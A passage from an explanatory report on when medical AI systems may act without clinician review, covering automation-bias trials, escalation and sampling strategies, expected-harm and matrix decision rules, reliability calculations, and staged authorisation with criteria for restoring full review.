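A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the problem. In it, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A hospital could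 copy this cheaply, though the improvement depends on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors.

Other studies are more encouraging about human review. *For the record* cites a finding that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. People correcting a transcript can usually compare it with, for example, a recording or their own memory of the visit, while a physician approving a prescription for an unfamiliar patient may have nothing to check it against. The paper also notes that omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

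Expertise also helps people catch mistakes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that wrong advice often made clinicians less accurate, but that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them, so a hospital can't assume that staff who say they distrust the AI will overrule it. The paper contrasts this result with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement.

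Reviewers can also err by ignoring sound warnings, as the clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often did. Frequent alerts can tire people and lead them to click past later ones. The experiments on automation bias are weak evidence about such fatigue, because their participants handled between six and 50 cases each, while every member of the ten-person team above would review 80 a day. According to Ghanem, older research by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people, including experts, become complacent about automation that is usually right, and that training doesn't fix this. People became vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied, which is another reason to slip known errors into the queue.

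### The case against relying on a clinician

Toro-Tobon writes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, and objects that this shifts responsibility from developers to busy doctors, who become ultimately responsible for the safety of systems they did not build and often cannot inspect. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a health information network's notice of an article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, reports their similar argument that time pressure and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval, making it "symbolic rather than substantive".

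Price warned in 2019 that local doctors might not catch bad recommendations. Price's *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides the work of governing medical AI into what a national regulator or accreditation laboratory can do, what a hospital has to do in its own environment, and what is left to the clinician. Price concludes that the present system leaves too much to the clinician, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

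This evidence undermines the common practice of treating a clinician's presence as proof of safety, although the correction of speech-recognition notes suggests that clinicians can contribute a great deal. If a hospital tells a regulator that doctors will catch the AI's mistakes, the regulator can ask what share they caught in a test.

### Checking fewer cases more carefully

The ten reviewers have 80 hours a day between them. If they had to approve all 10,000 cases, they would have about 29 seconds for each. They could instead spend six minutes on each of 800 cases and let the rest go ahead without review. Assume that 100 of the 10,000 cases are wrong and that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong cases they spend six minutes on.

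Most of the advantage of reviewing only 800 cases comes from choosing the right ones. If reviewers chose the 800 at random, they would see about eight errors and correct six. Hurriedly approving every case would do better if it caught even 7% of errors, so a random sample catches more only where approval has become almost automatic. If a good escalation rule chose the 800, they might contain 90 of the errors, and the reviewers would correct 72. To match that, people approving every case would have to catch 72% of errors at 29 seconds a case.

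Ghanem predicts that, when volume is high, auditing a sample of limited and reversible actions will catch more errors than approving each one, because people become complacent when they approve many actions. Ghanem says this hypothesis would be refuted if people kept catching the same share of errors as the volume rose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with AI agents in which selective escalation improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight at the same rate of false alarms. It also warns that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when nearly all actions are harmless. In its example, 710 of the 800 escalated cases would be false alarms, or about eight for every real error, and reviewers might start to dismiss every escalation.

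Random checks are still useful because they can find errors that an escalation rule misses. Ten of the 100 errors are among the 9,200 cases that nobody reviews. If staff also checked 100 of those cases at random each day, they would find one of these errors about every nine days. That is slow, but one discovery could lead to a correction in every copy of the system.

Checking a sample of decisions afterwards doesn't help the person whose case has already gone wrong, so Ghanem would limit it mainly to actions that staff can undo. A security system might immediately place a block that expires automatically on a suspicious source of network traffic, while a change to the code that controls logins would wait for approval. The person approving the change would record a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, to avoid just adopting it. Under Utah's draft bill, neither hurried approval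 nor spot checks count as meaningful review, so a clinic that switched from one to the other would not change its system's legal category, even if it caught more errors.

### What prescribers say they would accept

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Support was 5% or lower for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. It was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them.

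The survey then described calibrated escalation, in which the AI stops and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) chose the strongest answer available, that they would not permit AI to prescribe without this feature. They would not necessarily permit it with the feature, and LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that even then clinicians did not broadly endorse autonomous prescribing.

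Respondents also compared two escalating systems with one that never escalated, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe. They gave the calibrated system an average of 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so on average they considered unreliable escalation less safe than none. This is a problem for developers, because language models tend to be overconfident, and an overconfident system won't escalate errors in answers it is sure about. Respondents didn't agree on who should set the confidence level, but only 5.3% would leave it to the AI company.

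Respondents wanted different information in an escalated case depending on why the AI was unsure. If several drugs were reasonable, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options. If the AI had seen few similar patients, 36.9% still wanted the options, but 46.9% wanted only the patient's clinical data and no recommendation. Leaving out a poorly supported recommendation would also prevent a tired reviewer from accepting it.

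Respondents rated how responsible each of five parties would be if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed. On average, they held organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than individuals (the clinician and the patient). The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician had agreed with it. Grouping the clinician with the patient understates how responsible respondents held the clinician, because they put little blame on the patient. One respondent wrote that if clinicians were responsible at all, "then I would never want to use AI".

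Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect some bias towards negative views. They also did not ask whether clinicians would still accept responsibility without enough time to get to know the case, which is the most important question for a team that reviews 800 escalated cases a day.

### Where nobody is available to review

The places with the most to gain from autonomous AI often have the fewest people who could supervise it. A rule that a doctor must approve each case protects patients in a city hospital, but it effectively bans the system in a district without doctors. If the rule is dropped there, patients depend mainly on the system's own reliability, and an error may go unnoticed for months. Several remedies could help, but each replaces only part of the missing supervision.

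**Remote review** gives a site access to skill it lacks. Suppose a rural clinic's AI handles 200 cases a day and escalates 8% of them. At six minutes each, the 16 escalated cases take 96 minutes, so one doctor working an eight-hour day elsewhere could cover five such clinics. If every case needed a doctor's approval, a single clinic would need two and a half doctors. Some places can therefore afford remote review with escalation but not universal approval. However, the doctor knows only what the clinic records and sends. If nobody at the clinic can examine an abdomen, the doctor has to decide without that examination, and the clinic loses the doctor's help whenever the connection fails.

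**Narrower tasks** reduce the need for a reviewer. A clinic could let the AI renew only a short list of low-risk drugs for stable patients, which is also the use that surveyed prescribers opposed least. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge the argument that tight limits and cautious design might make a system safe without elaborate measures of confidence. But a person or program still has to recognise patients who fall outside the limits, and those patients get only the care they had before. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs can verify much of an agent's coding work, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. Software teams can therefore give AI broader tasks with less human review.

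**Automatic escalation** directs people's limited attention to doubtful cases, but it needs someone available to review them. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested software that checks a language model's clinical answers against fixed safety rules and tries to repair those that break them. When the software withheld answers it couldn't repair and referred those cases to a clinician, at most 6% of the answers that reached users broke a rule, whichever of five models produced them. When there was no clinician and unrepaired answers went straight to users, between 0% and 50% broke a rule, depending on the model. The weakest model did well with referral only because the software withheld more than half of its answers, which would have created a great deal of work for staff.

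The clinician in that experiment was hypothetical. Wu and colleagues counted a withheld answer as safe without anyone having to deal with the case. They also had an emergency physician review 50 outputs from a larger model. None of the 20 that the software intercepted was harmful, but all lacked critical information because they told the user to consult a provider, which is little better than a refusal in a clinic without one. The physician rated five of the 30 answers that passed the checks as potentially harmful, two of them at the most severe level. These contained clinical reasoning errors, such as a misread laboratory result, which the rules were not designed to catch.

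**Audit after the fact** doesn't need a reviewer on site or on call. A health ministry could have a central team examine a few hundred cases a month from all its rural clinics and look for repeated mistakes. Manheim and Homewood warn that an audit works only if the auditors can establish what happened. Another review may find an error that auditors missed through carelessness, but more reviews won't help if they don't understand that kind of failure. This is harder in rural clinics, because a patient whom the AI wrongly reassured may never come back, and the record will then look the same as that of a patient who recovered. The team would need to trace some patients after their visits and have the power to switch the system off.

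## Combining the criteria into a decision

The four criteria can conflict. In a rural clinic, for example, poor alternatives favor letting the AI act autonomously, but the lack of anyone to catch its errors counts against it. Officials who have to approve or refuse a system therefore need a way to combine the criteria.

Most proposals use one of three kinds of rule. Under an expected-harm rule, officials estimate how much harm each option would do on average and choose the option with the least. Under a matrix rule, they rate the task on a few scales and look up the permitted level of autonomy in a table. Under a threshold rule, the system must reach a minimum on every criterion, however well it does on the others.

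### Expected harm in two places

Suppose clinicians harm 3% of the patients they see, through errors such as missed diagnoses and wrong drugs. Among people who need care but see nobody, 10% come to harm. An AI system acting alone would harm 4% of its patients. For now, all harms count equally.

In a rural district, clinicians see 40% of the people who need care. The overall rate of harm is 40% of 3% plus 60% of 10%, or 7.2%. In a city where clinicians see 95%, the same calculation gives 3.35%.

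| Option | Harm in the district | Harm in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Present service | 7.2% | 3.35% |
| AI for everyone | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| AI only for people who would see nobody | 3.6% | 3.05% |

Replacing the present service with the AI for everyone would reduce harm in the district but increase it in the city, even though the system is equally accurate in both. This difference is the simplest argument for a context-sensitive standard. The AI and the present service would cause equal harm where clinicians see six-sevenths (about 86%) of the people who need care.

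However, the choice of which options to compare can matter as much as the error rates. Officials who compared only the top two rows would approve AI for everyone in the district and keep the present service in the city. Both decisions would be mistakes, because using AI only for people who would otherwise see nobody does less harm than either option in both places. The clinicians are better than the AI, so there is no reason to take their patients away.

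Clinicians could also use the AI for advice. If they then harmed only 2.5% of their patients, and the AI acted alone for the 5% of people in the city who would otherwise see nobody, the city's rate would fall to about 2.6%. The AI would then have to get below 2.5%, rather than 3%, before it made sense to replace the clinicians. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar result for people who don't notice how far the AI's information overlaps with their own, and so give it too much weight. When the overlap is moderate, people with AI still do better than people alone, so the AI has to be more capable than a person by some margin before it should act alone. When the overlap is severe, the AI should act alone as soon as it is more capable than the person.

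### Changing the numbers

Let *k* be the rate of harm among people treated by clinicians, *u* the rate among people who see nobody, and *m* the rate among people treated by the AI. Using the AI for everyone causes as much harm as the present service when clinicians see a share (*u* − *m*)/(*u* − *k*) of the people who need care. This break-even share is 86% if the AI harms 4% of patients, 57% if it harms 6%, and 29% if it harms 8%.

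The AI's rate of harm may well differ between the place where it was tested and the place where it would be used. If the 4% came from a teaching hospital and the true figure in the district is 8%, using the AI for everyone would raise harm there from 7.2% to 8%. Using it only for people who would otherwise see nobody would still reduce harm, to 6%. A local test therefore matters more for the plan to use the AI for everyone.

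The rate of harm among people who see nobody is just as important, and it is the hardest to measure. If it is 5%, the district's overall harm rate under the present service is 4.2%, and using AI for everyone would barely lower it. If it is 3.5%, even the people who would otherwise see nobody are better off without the AI.

Rare catastrophic errors can change the answer too. Suppose the AI makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, and officials count such a death as 200 times as bad as an ordinary harm. The AI's rate then rises from 4% to the equivalent of 6%. Using the AI for people who would otherwise see nobody is still better than the present service in both places. If officials count a death as more than 600 times as bad, the AI becomes worse than no care at all. They cannot determine by experiment which figure to use. A fair calculation would also count the deaths that clinicians and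 untreated illness cause, which may be more common than deaths caused by the AI.

Evaluators would need to see about 30,000 cases without a fatal mistake to be 95% confident that the AI makes such mistakes in fewer than one in 10,000 cases.

An average is also the same whether 100 deaths are spread over a year or all happen on the day of a faulty software update. Hospitals have good reason to fear the faulty update more, because it could overwhelm the staff who have to fix the problem. Officials who share this concern have to add a separate limit on the worst cases.

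### When review has a cost

The example leaves out what it costs to check the AI's work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for software agents. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors can build on earlier errors that nobody caught, so the harm per action grows by a factor of 1 + *βa*, where *β* measures how readily errors spread. The average cost per action is then

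*r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

which is lowest when *a* = (*r* − *h*)/(2*βh*), as long as that lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, *h* is a third of *r* and the best value of *a* is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. If errors spread as readily but each did twice as much harm, the best value would drop to about 0.2, and people should review four-fifths. Once *h* exceeds *r*, they should review everything.

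The paper calls this a conceptual model, not an estimate from data. It shows why small increases in harm can justify a lot more review. But the formula counts no harm from reviewed actions, as if reviewers caught every error. If reviewers miss half the errors, each review prevents less harm than the formula assumes, and the formula will set the level of review too high.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies expected harm to the different question of how widely a company should release an advanced model that could help cyberattackers. It separates the harm the model adds from the harm that would happen anyway, and compares the result for each way of releasing the model with an acceptable range. In its illustrative figures for June 2026, public access to the most advanced models exceeded the range, and only keeping them inside the company fell clearly below it. Access for trusted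 customers might have been acceptable if independent audits had shown that the safeguards worked. The paper presents this structure as more reliable than its dollar figures, which rest partly on assumed scenarios.

Officials also have to decide what counts as harm. In the district, using AI for everyone reduces average harm but raises the risk from 3% to 4% for people who would otherwise have seen a clinician. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether officials consider total harm or harm to each person, and a more precise error rate would not settle which to use. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) says there is often no single correct notion of harm, and treats the choice between aggregate harm, individual harm and harm relative to a particular baseline as a moral one.

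### A minimum on every criterion

Suppose officials use a threshold rule. Before the AI may act alone for any group of patients, it must harm no more than 5% of them in a local test, do better than what they would otherwise get, and come within two points of the clinicians' results. Staff must also catch at least 80% of the errors that managers plant in a sample of cases.

In the city, 5% of people would see nobody, and using the AI for them could meet all four conditions. In the district, the same use fails because there are no staff to catch the planted errors. The 60% of people there who see nobody would continue to be harmed at a rate of 10%. The rule would therefore allow the AI in the city, where few people need it, but not in the district, where most do.

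There is a good argument for this, even though it looks perverse. If nobody in the district can recognise the AI's errors, nobody will find out that its true rate of harm is 12% instead of 4%. Weak oversight makes the other estimates less trustworthy, so officials shouldn't simply weigh it against the benefits. A threshold also stops a developer from making up for poor oversight with large claims about unmet need. The drawback is that a small difference can decide the outcome, so that a team that catches 79% of planted errors fails while one that catches 81% passes.

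*When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes a protocol for organisations that passes each task through a series of gates. Its questions include how serious an error would be, whether a manual backup exists, how many hours the organisation could manage without the system, and whether regulations require a human in the loop. Some of these are natural thresholds. If the law requires a person to review each decision, the AI can't legally decide alone, however accurate it is. Others, such as how hard a decision is to reverse, are matters of degree and easier to weigh against benefits.

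Officials can also combine the approaches by ruling out any option that fails any of a few essential conditions, then choosing the remaining option with the lowest expected harm. In the district, that might mean paying for remote reviewers so that the AI could meet the oversight condition.

### HAIF's matrix

A matrix needs less data than an expected-harm calculation. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes one for teams of professionals who give AI work such as writing code and drafting reports. The name stands for Human–AI Integration Framework. For each task, the team makes four ratings:

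- **Structure** is how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected output are.
- **Verifiability** is how feasible it is to check the output.
- **Consequence** is how bad an error would be. A legal, financial or safety problem counts as high.
- **Demonstrated capability** is the quality the team has observed from the AI on this type of task, rated as unproven, emerging, established or mature.

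The ratings place each task in one of four tiers. At Tier 1, the AI helps a person do the work, and at Tier 2, a person reviews each output before delivery. At Tier 3, outputs go ahead and people check a sample, starting at 20% if the team has no past data. At Tier 4, the AI works independently within set limits, with periodic audits. Tiers 3 and 4 therefore count as autonomous deployment. The team doesn't use AI for tasks marked "AI-restricted".

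| Structure | Verifiability | Demonstrated capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
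| Low on either structure or verifiability | | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

Only four of the 21 results allow the AI to act without review, and none of those is for a high-consequence task. The matrix therefore has built-in thresholds, and a task whose output is hard to check stays at Tier 1 or below no matter how mature the AI's capability is.

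Bara's key rule is that the capability rating can rise only on evidence from lower tiers. An AI system that has never done a type of task starts as unproven, even if it leads every benchmark. This keeps a team from assuming that a model that writes good code will also write good legal summaries. Bara recommends at least three work cycles at Tier 1 before a move to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and eight more before Tier 4. With two-week cycles, reaching Tier 4 takes about 32 weeks.

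The matrix leaves room for judgement, partly because it omits some combinations, such as emerging AI capability on a highly structured, easily checked task. In Bara's invented example, a software team assigns an update to its user documentation to Tier 2, with medium verifiability and consequence and emerging capability. The matrix would have assigned Tier 1 to a task with those ratings and medium structure. The AI's draft needs significant revision, and the team moves documentation down to Tier 1 for the next cycle. Bara hasn't tested the framework in a real organisation and describes its numbers as reasoned estimates.

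HAIF has no criterion for what would happen without the AI. That makes sense in an office, where a colleague can usually do the work instead. But because errors in treatment decisions have serious consequences, HAIF would allow at most Tier 2 for them in both the district and the city, even though only the city could supply a reviewer for each case.

The key rule also creates a problem for the district, because the AI can only get a higher rating through supervised work and the district has nobody to supervise it. The district could rely on evidence from the city, though the results might not carry over, or pay remote clinicians to review every case for a few months.

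Zheng and colleagues use a simpler procedure at ExxonMobil. After rating an agent's capability, reviewers use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk is acceptable at a given level of autonomy. If it is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company doesn't deploy the agent in that form. One of its systems helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil and gas field reports a year. The system could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it give advice, because nobody can check its outputs against an independent source and engineers can't undo a wrong equipment size once the part is down the well. These two reasons are similar to Bara's criteria of verifiability and consequence. The procedure is easy to use, but two reviewers with different ideas of acceptable risk could give the same agent different permissions.

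### READY and the reliability of the whole arrangement

An organisation can also start by deciding how reliable the AI and its reviewers must be together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) presents a method for finding the cheapest way to reach that target. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and most of the researchers work at the company Scale AI.

They tested it on 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, an agent works out whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and a confidence level. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to a clinician.

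Let *c* be the share of verdicts that stand without review, *a* the share of those that are correct, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Overall reliability is the weighted average

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

With Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, 70.4% of the verdicts in the final test were accepted without review, and about 83.8% of those were correct. The other 29.6% went to review. Chatrath and colleagues had no real reviewers, so they assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time. Overall reliability was therefore 0.704 × 83.8% + 0.296 × 90%, or 85.6%.

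The assumption that review succeeds 90% of the time put every target above 90% out of reach for these agents. Overall reliability is a weighted average of the success rates for reviewed and unreviewed cases, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Verdicts that stood without review were correct less than 90% of the time at every threshold tested. Even when the agents kept only the half of the cases they were most confident about, the best agent got 83.7% of them right. Sending more cases to review raised overall reliability towards 90%, which it reached only when every case was reviewed. A better agent could have exceeded 90%. If half of the verdicts stood and 96% of those were correct, overall reliability would be 93%.

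Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound reached the target, which was 76% in the main comparison. To allow for luck in the first half, they chose thresholds that beat the target there by five points. Across a range of targets, 95% of the arrangements chosen this way qualified, compared with 46% without the margin.

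An organisation doesn't need to find the best threshold. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that a similar method, based on a pilot and expert evaluations, can reach a desired level of automation without identifying the optimal rule. Considering more thresholds gives the organisation more choice but leaves less pilot data for judging each one.

The results show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much supervision an agent needs.

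| Agent | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Overall reliability | Lower bound | Qualified at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

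Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, so there were few possible thresholds, and none short of full review met the requirement. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, but its reliability was too close to the target for the evidence to show that the target was met.

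The results depend heavily on how often reviewers are assumed to be right. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed success rate from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to review across all the targets rose from 53% to 76%. They also calculated that reviewers would need a success rate of at least 67.7% for the arrangement with Claude Sonnet 5 to qualify, and 80.5% for the one with GPT-5.4. A hospital could compare these figures with its own staff's success rate. It would have to measure that rate under a realistic workload and on cases that the agent escalates, which may be harder than average.

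The 76% target was also low, since two of the agents in the table scored 75.7% without any review. READY can show how to reach a target, but it can't set the target, which should depend on the available alternative.

For work in which some failures are much worse than others, READY offers an optional limit on the average loss in the worst cases. This would address the faulty update better than an average over all cases does, but it needs a lot of data. In a test of 375 cases, the worst 1% is about four cases. When there are too few cases, Chatrath and colleagues recommend concluding that the evidence is insufficient rather than loosening the limit.

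### What happened to a weighted score

It is tempting to turn every criterion into a number, give each a weight and add them up. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, tested a rule of this kind at the Mayo Clinic, using old intensive-care records. Their trust score is

*T* = 0.60*C* + 0.24*E* + 0.16*S*,

where *C* is the model's confidence in its prediction, *E* is an automated rating of its explanation, and *S* measures how well the explanation matches simplified statements of clinical guidelines. A prediction may go ahead if *T* is at least 0.5 + 0.2(1 − *E*), so a better explanation also lowers the bar. Putting the two together gives a single condition:

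0.60*C* + 0.44*E* + 0.16*S* ≥ 0.70.

Yu and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean permission to give recommendations within a supervised workflow, which is less than autonomous deployment. But how the score behaves matters for any decision that uses weights.

The study used records of 5,000 patients from each of three databases. Two, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, come from the same Boston medical centre, and the third, eICU, covers about 200 American hospitals. The models predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours or die in hospital.

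In the main test, on 1,000 patients, the rule let 765 predictions through, and 141 of them were wrong. Yu and colleagues then ignored explanations and guidelines and held back the 235 predictions with the lowest confidence. This let 140 errors through, and the two methods agreed on 99.4% of decisions. In 18 further combinations of model and data, the two methods agreed on every decision. When the researchers used actual outcomes to search for better weights, the best result gave all the weight to confidence.

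This is because the explanation and guideline ratings hardly varied between patients. Their standard deviations were 0.011 and 0.004, compared with 0.113 for confidence. After multiplying by the weights in the combined condition, these become about 0.005 for explanations, 0.0006 for guidelines and 0.068 for confidence. The explanation rating had almost three-quarters of the weight of confidence but about a fourteenth of its effect on which patients' predictions went ahead. It mainly moved the cut-off for a whole model.

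Three physicians also rated the usefulness of 50 explanations, and their ratings had no significant correlation with the automated explanation rating (*r* = −0.15). The explanations contained errors, and the physicians knew whether each prediction had been right, so the study can't show whether the automated rating would work on good explanations.

The explanation rating did vary, and it could have been more dangerous, because a weighted sum can let a persuasive explanation make up for low confidence. A model with an explanation rating of 0.9 and a typical guideline rating of 0.66 would need only about 33% confidence to meet the combined condition. But a model choosing between two outcomes is always at least 50% confident in the one it picks, so every prediction would go ahead, including those no better than a coin toss. This never happened in the study because no model had an explanation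 rating above 0.40.

Yu and colleagues instead suggest that a hospital set a maximum error rate for the predictions it accepts. It then uses a statistical test to look for a threshold on the model's confidence that keeps errors within that limit, with 95% confidence. For predicting death, the models met a 10% limit while accepting 86% to 97% of predictions. For predicting long stays, the main model accepted an average of only 15% even with a 20% limit, and in half of the repeated trials no threshold passed the test. A larger sample for setting the threshold would have helped.

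This is a clear improvement on a score with no guarantee, but a hospital may still certify a useless model if the error budget counts all errors alike. Only 9.2% of the eICU patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would stay within the 10% budget while missing every death. The budget therefore has to distinguish between kinds of error.

Officials can check a weighted score by removing each component in turn and counting how many decisions change. When Yu and colleagues removed the guideline rating, 31 of the 1,000 decisions in the main test changed, but no decisions changed in 15 of the 18 other combinations. A component that can be removed without changing any decisions only makes the score look more thorough than it is.

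Some criteria also don't belong in a score for individual cases. A clinic's alternatives and oversight capacity are much the same for every patient on a given day, so including them would just move the cut-off without anyone having to defend the change. Officials could instead use these criteria openly to set the error budget, and use the AI's confidence to decide which cases go to a person. Yu and colleagues recommend a similar split, in which a review of a system's transparency influences its error budget and its confidence determines how each case is handled.

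### Leaving the trade-offs to a committee

Some proposals for hospitals avoid fixed weights. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2026) sets out an algorithm for clinicians and administrators, who first check whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the system, then look for practical, ethical and legal problems in using it. Next they estimate its risks and benefits and place it in one of three categories. Finally, they consider its cost and whether patients need to give consent.

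A minimal-risk system, such as one that writes discharge summaries, can go straight into use with monitoring. A moderate-risk system, such as one that ranks emergency patients by urgency, needs approval from a research ethics committee, human oversight and a study comparing it with existing practice. A high-risk system, such as one that selects embryos, needs earlier and more cautious trials. Allen and colleagues give a moderate-risk rating to Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would talk to patients before surgery and seek their consent. At first, a surgeon would review every patient's consent, and later perhaps only the cases that the chatbot, a clinician or the patient had flagged.

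They define risk as the probability of a harm times its severity times the uncertainty of the estimates, where uncertainty is one divided by confidence. Poor evidence therefore makes a harm count for more, which is suitably cautious, but they use the same formula for benefits. Taken literally, a benefit that the evaluators are only 25% confident about would count four times as much as the same benefit with full confidence, so a developer could improve a system's case by offering weaker evidence. Dividing benefits by uncertainty instead of multiplying would fix this.

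Allen and colleagues give no numerical cut-offs for the categories, to keep the algorithm flexible. The clinicians who would introduce the system weigh its risks and benefits in a round-table discussion. If the balance is unclear, they consult a wide range of experts. If those experts reasonably disagree, the hospital may still consider the system. Omitting cut-offs avoids false precision, but two hospitals with identical evidence could put the same system in different categories.

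Palmer and Schwan (2023), in *More Process, Less Principles*, explain why more principles wouldn't solve this. Official guidelines often list values such as autonomy, fairness and preventing harm without ranking them, so they give no answer when two values conflict. People also interpret the same value differently, and a short list can leave out something important. For example, caring may be what matters most when a nursing home is considering buying robots to keep residents company, but no general list Palmer and Schwan know of includes it.

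Palmer and Schwan instead propose a committee of nurses, doctors, administrators, patients and representatives of the developer. It collects concerns through interviews and surveys, identifies the values behind them, and ranks those values for that place. It then decides whether and how to use the technology, and meets regularly to review the results. Clinicians and administrators keep the final say, within the law and medical ethics. Palmer and Schwan expect a home in rural Thailand and one in New York to reach different decisions, and regard that as a strength.

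A committee is well placed to decide how much worse a death is than an unnecessary test, or whether some patients should accept slightly more risk so that others get care. But discussion can't establish how often the AI makes a fatal error. Palmer and Schwan also say that the method of gathering views has to suit the population. In the rural district, the 60% who see nobody have the most at stake, so the committee would have to look for them outside the clinic.

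## Granting autonomy in stages, and taking it back

Officials have to make their first decision about an AI system when they know least about it. Staged authorisation lets them grant a little autonomy and wait for evidence before granting more. Utah has tried this with Doctronic, the company whose AI handles prescription renewals. The state has published much of the paperwork, including documents from its dispute with doctors who wanted the pilot suspended.

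### What each stage is for

Under staged authorisation, a system usually has to do well on past or simulated cases before it deals with a patient. At the next stage, a person approves every action before it takes effect. After that, the system's actions take effect immediately and someone checks all of them later. In the last stage, people check only a sample.

When staff review every AI decision before it takes effect, the organisation learns how often they would change it, and patients are protected from the mistakes reviewers catch. Checking every case afterwards takes about as much staff time, but patients no longer wait for approval, and mistakes can reach them before anyone checks. An organisation that adopted AI to relieve its staff therefore gets little relief until it checks only a sample of cases, so it has a reason to rush the earlier stages that produce evidence about the AI's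 decisions.

Deciding in advance what results would justify giving the AI more autonomy helps prevent this. For example, a hospital might expand the AI's autonomy only if physicians overturn no more than 2% of its recommendations over 500 cases. If the hospital sets the threshold after seeing the results, a manager who wants to expand will probably find them good enough. It also helps to change one thing at a time. If a hospital adds 20 drugs and drops prior approval in the same month, and errors then rise, it won't know which change to reverse.

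Some events justify an immediate return to full review, including a death that the AI may have caused, a new version of the underlying model and a review team that has fallen behind. Gradual deterioration is harder to notice. Suppose that 1% of an AI's renewals are normally wrong, that staff check 100 at random each month, and that the hospital restores full review if four or more of them are wrong. If the error rate stayed at 1%, the sample would still reach that threshold by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the sample would reach it in about 74% of months. A threshold of three would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

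Restoring full review also takes more reviewers. A team that normally checks 5% of cases would have to check 20 times as many overnight. If the hospital has no reserve reviewers, it can only let the system keep acting autonomously or shut the service down, which harms patients who rely on it. The hospital therefore has to plan how it will take autonomy back, including who will review the cases, before it grants any.

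### Putting the permission in writing

Staff and inspectors need a record of what the current stage allows. In medicine, this can be a clinical automation scope of practice, modeled on the rules for what a nurse or pharmacist may do. It names the actions the AI may take, the person answerable for them and the date the permission expires. For example, it might let the AI renew one blood pressure drug for up to 90 days for adults who have had a kidney test in the past year. The permission would expire on 30 June, and a named physician would be answerable for the results.

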